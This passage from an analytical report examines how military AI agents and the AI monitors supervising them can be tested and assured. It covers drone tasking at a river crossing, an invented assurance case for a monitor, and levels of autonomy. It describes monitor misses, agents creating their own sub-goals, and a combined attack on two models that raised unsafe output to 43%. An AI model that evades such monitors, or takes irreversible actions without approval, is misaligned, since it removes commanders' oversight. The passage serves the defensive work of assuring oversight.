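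*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a partial remedy: asking a person when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. At the river, the agents could then move drones freely within the limits but would need approval to fire. Irreversible actions are easy to specify, but catching ambiguous ones still depends on the software detecting when it can't identify what its sensors show.

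### Why test results may not hold in the field

To choose between these designs, a commander needs to know how the agents and monitors will behave in the field. Richard and colleagues drew their 240 testing practices from 26 documents on AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and also interviewed about a dozen experts. For each practice, they asked what it assumes about the system under test. These are the eight assumptions that agents weaken:

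| Area | What established testing assumes | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents invent new sequences of actions |
| Specification | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose their own sources while working |
| Specification | The connected tools and systems stay within a known set | Agents can gain tools and sub-agents after certification |
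| Stability | Repeated trials come from the same stable process | Small differences early in a task change the later steps |
| Stability | Evidence remains valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a software update |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities and create sub-goals |
| Combination | A component's tests predict how it behaves in the whole system | Each agent's input may be another agent's output |
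| Supervision | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents are opaque, change over time and work quickly |

Their example of sampling by class involves two proposals to reassign a unit. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" might test only the harmless one and conclude that the system handles reassignments safely.

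Another example is a system that keeps a shared picture of the sea across changes of watch. It passes on its own earlier inferences along with observations, and the next officer can't tell which is which. After a few weeks, these inferences may have changed how the system behaves, but current practice does not require new tests because nobody has changed the software.

Combining systems causes further problems. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each produced unsafe output less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who used both together succeeded 43% of the time. The individual results were correct but poorly predicted the result for the pair.

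In all these cases, accurate test data can still fail to support the claim the army wants to make. The data describe one version of the system, with one memory and one set of connections, under the testers' conditions. To apply them to a fielded system, someone has to show that the differences don't matter, and Richard and colleagues find that this is the step that agents undermine.

They think narrower claims are still possible if the methods mature. An army might show that a system is reliable in one defined role, that a checker blocks certain actions, or that results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. The public evidence would not support a claim that the system is safe for command and control in general.

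They did not test any agents, and they inferred most of the problems from how agents and testing methods work. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They did not assess the last of the eight assumptions, human supervision, because that would require experiments with people and a stable measure of the system's behaviour, so they cannot tell a commander whether an officer would supervise the agents at the river well enough.

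### An assurance case for sensor tasking

An assurance case sets out why people should trust a system for a particular use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two, with reasons why test results should apply in the field.

Suppose an army wants to let a monitor supervise the agents that direct three unarmed drones at the river. A short assurance case, with invented figures, might look like this:

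1. Claim: while the drones watch the three crossings, the monitor blocks at least 95% of harmful taskings and at most 2% of acceptable ones. A harmful tasking leaves a crossing unwatched for more than ten minutes or reveals to the enemy which crossing matters most.
2. Evidence: the monitor blocked 294 of 300 harmful taskings and 12 of 1,000 acceptable ones. Officers decided which were harmful. Testers included jamming and false sensor reports, gave the agents up to three days of accumulated memory, and repeated 50 cases 20 times to see whether the monitor changed its mind.
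3. Argument: the agents in the field use the same models, tools and drones as in the tests. The monitor receives the same records. Their memory is cleared every three days, so it never grows beyond what the testers examined.

Allowing for chance, six misses in 300 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 4%, and 12 false alarms in 1,000 with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.9%, so both results support the claim. However, the argument is weakened because the testers invented the harmful taskings and an enemy may find others. The claim also does not cover whether the agents interpret the pictures correctly, so the army could not use it to justify a strike.

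Richard and colleagues recommend that evidence have defined expiry conditions and that someone own the remaining risk. Here, the evidence would expire if any of the following happened:

- Someone changed the model, instructions or tools of the agents or the monitor.
- Another drone or sub-agent joined the group.
- The drones moved to a different area, or the enemy began using a new kind of deception.
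- A weekly audit found more misses or false alarms than the claim allows.
- Thirty days passed without new tests.

A named officer would need the authority to suspend the system. When the evidence expired, the drones could fly fixed patrols until testers renewed it.

The army could also keep an unchanged copy of the tested system, feed it some of the live inputs and compare its decisions with those of the system in the field. Comparing each week only with the week before could miss a slow decline. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how large a change should trigger new tests. The 30 days and the audit limits are therefore judgements that the officer must be ready to defend.

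### Do graded levels tell a commander what to do?

Annett and Giordano, who work at the National Defense University in Washington, take a different approach in the second part of *Losing the Loop*. They describe five levels of autonomy and the human involvement each one requires:

| Level | What the system does | The person's role | Main risk | Required involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Too much confidence in the output | Interpret and validate the output |
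| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Decides, relying on AI | Considering too few options | Question the assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Set points for intervention and enforce reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Authorises the design and mission | Responsibility spread across many people | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
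| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Sets strategy, away from the action | Harm nobody can attribute, escalation | Test beforehand and set limits in doctrine |

The levels help show how a person's role can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, would be roughly at level 2, where the danger is that the agents narrow the options before the commander sees them. A practical response is to ask which options the agents left out.

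They are less useful for choosing a level. Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when risk is high and would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. Missile defence is both high-risk and urgent, so their advice supports both deeper human involvement and more autonomy. They also call for a human in the loop at "defined escalation thresholds" but do not set the thresholds.

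The levels are also hard to apply when another AI does the supervising. If an AI monitor approves strikes while a commander can halt the guns, the arrangement could be at level 3, which requires enforced reviews by people, or level 4, which requires ethical limits in the system. The commander would probably want both safeguards.

The four tests can help him choose a level for each task, but he must still specify what the required involvement means in practice. For level 3, an "enforced review" might mean that an officer examines 20 taskings every hour and catches at least 80% of the errors that testers plant. He could put that claim in an assurance case and check it in an exercise. The result would depend on the officer's skill, workload and fatigue as well as the software, and public testing methods do not yet cover how to measure these together.
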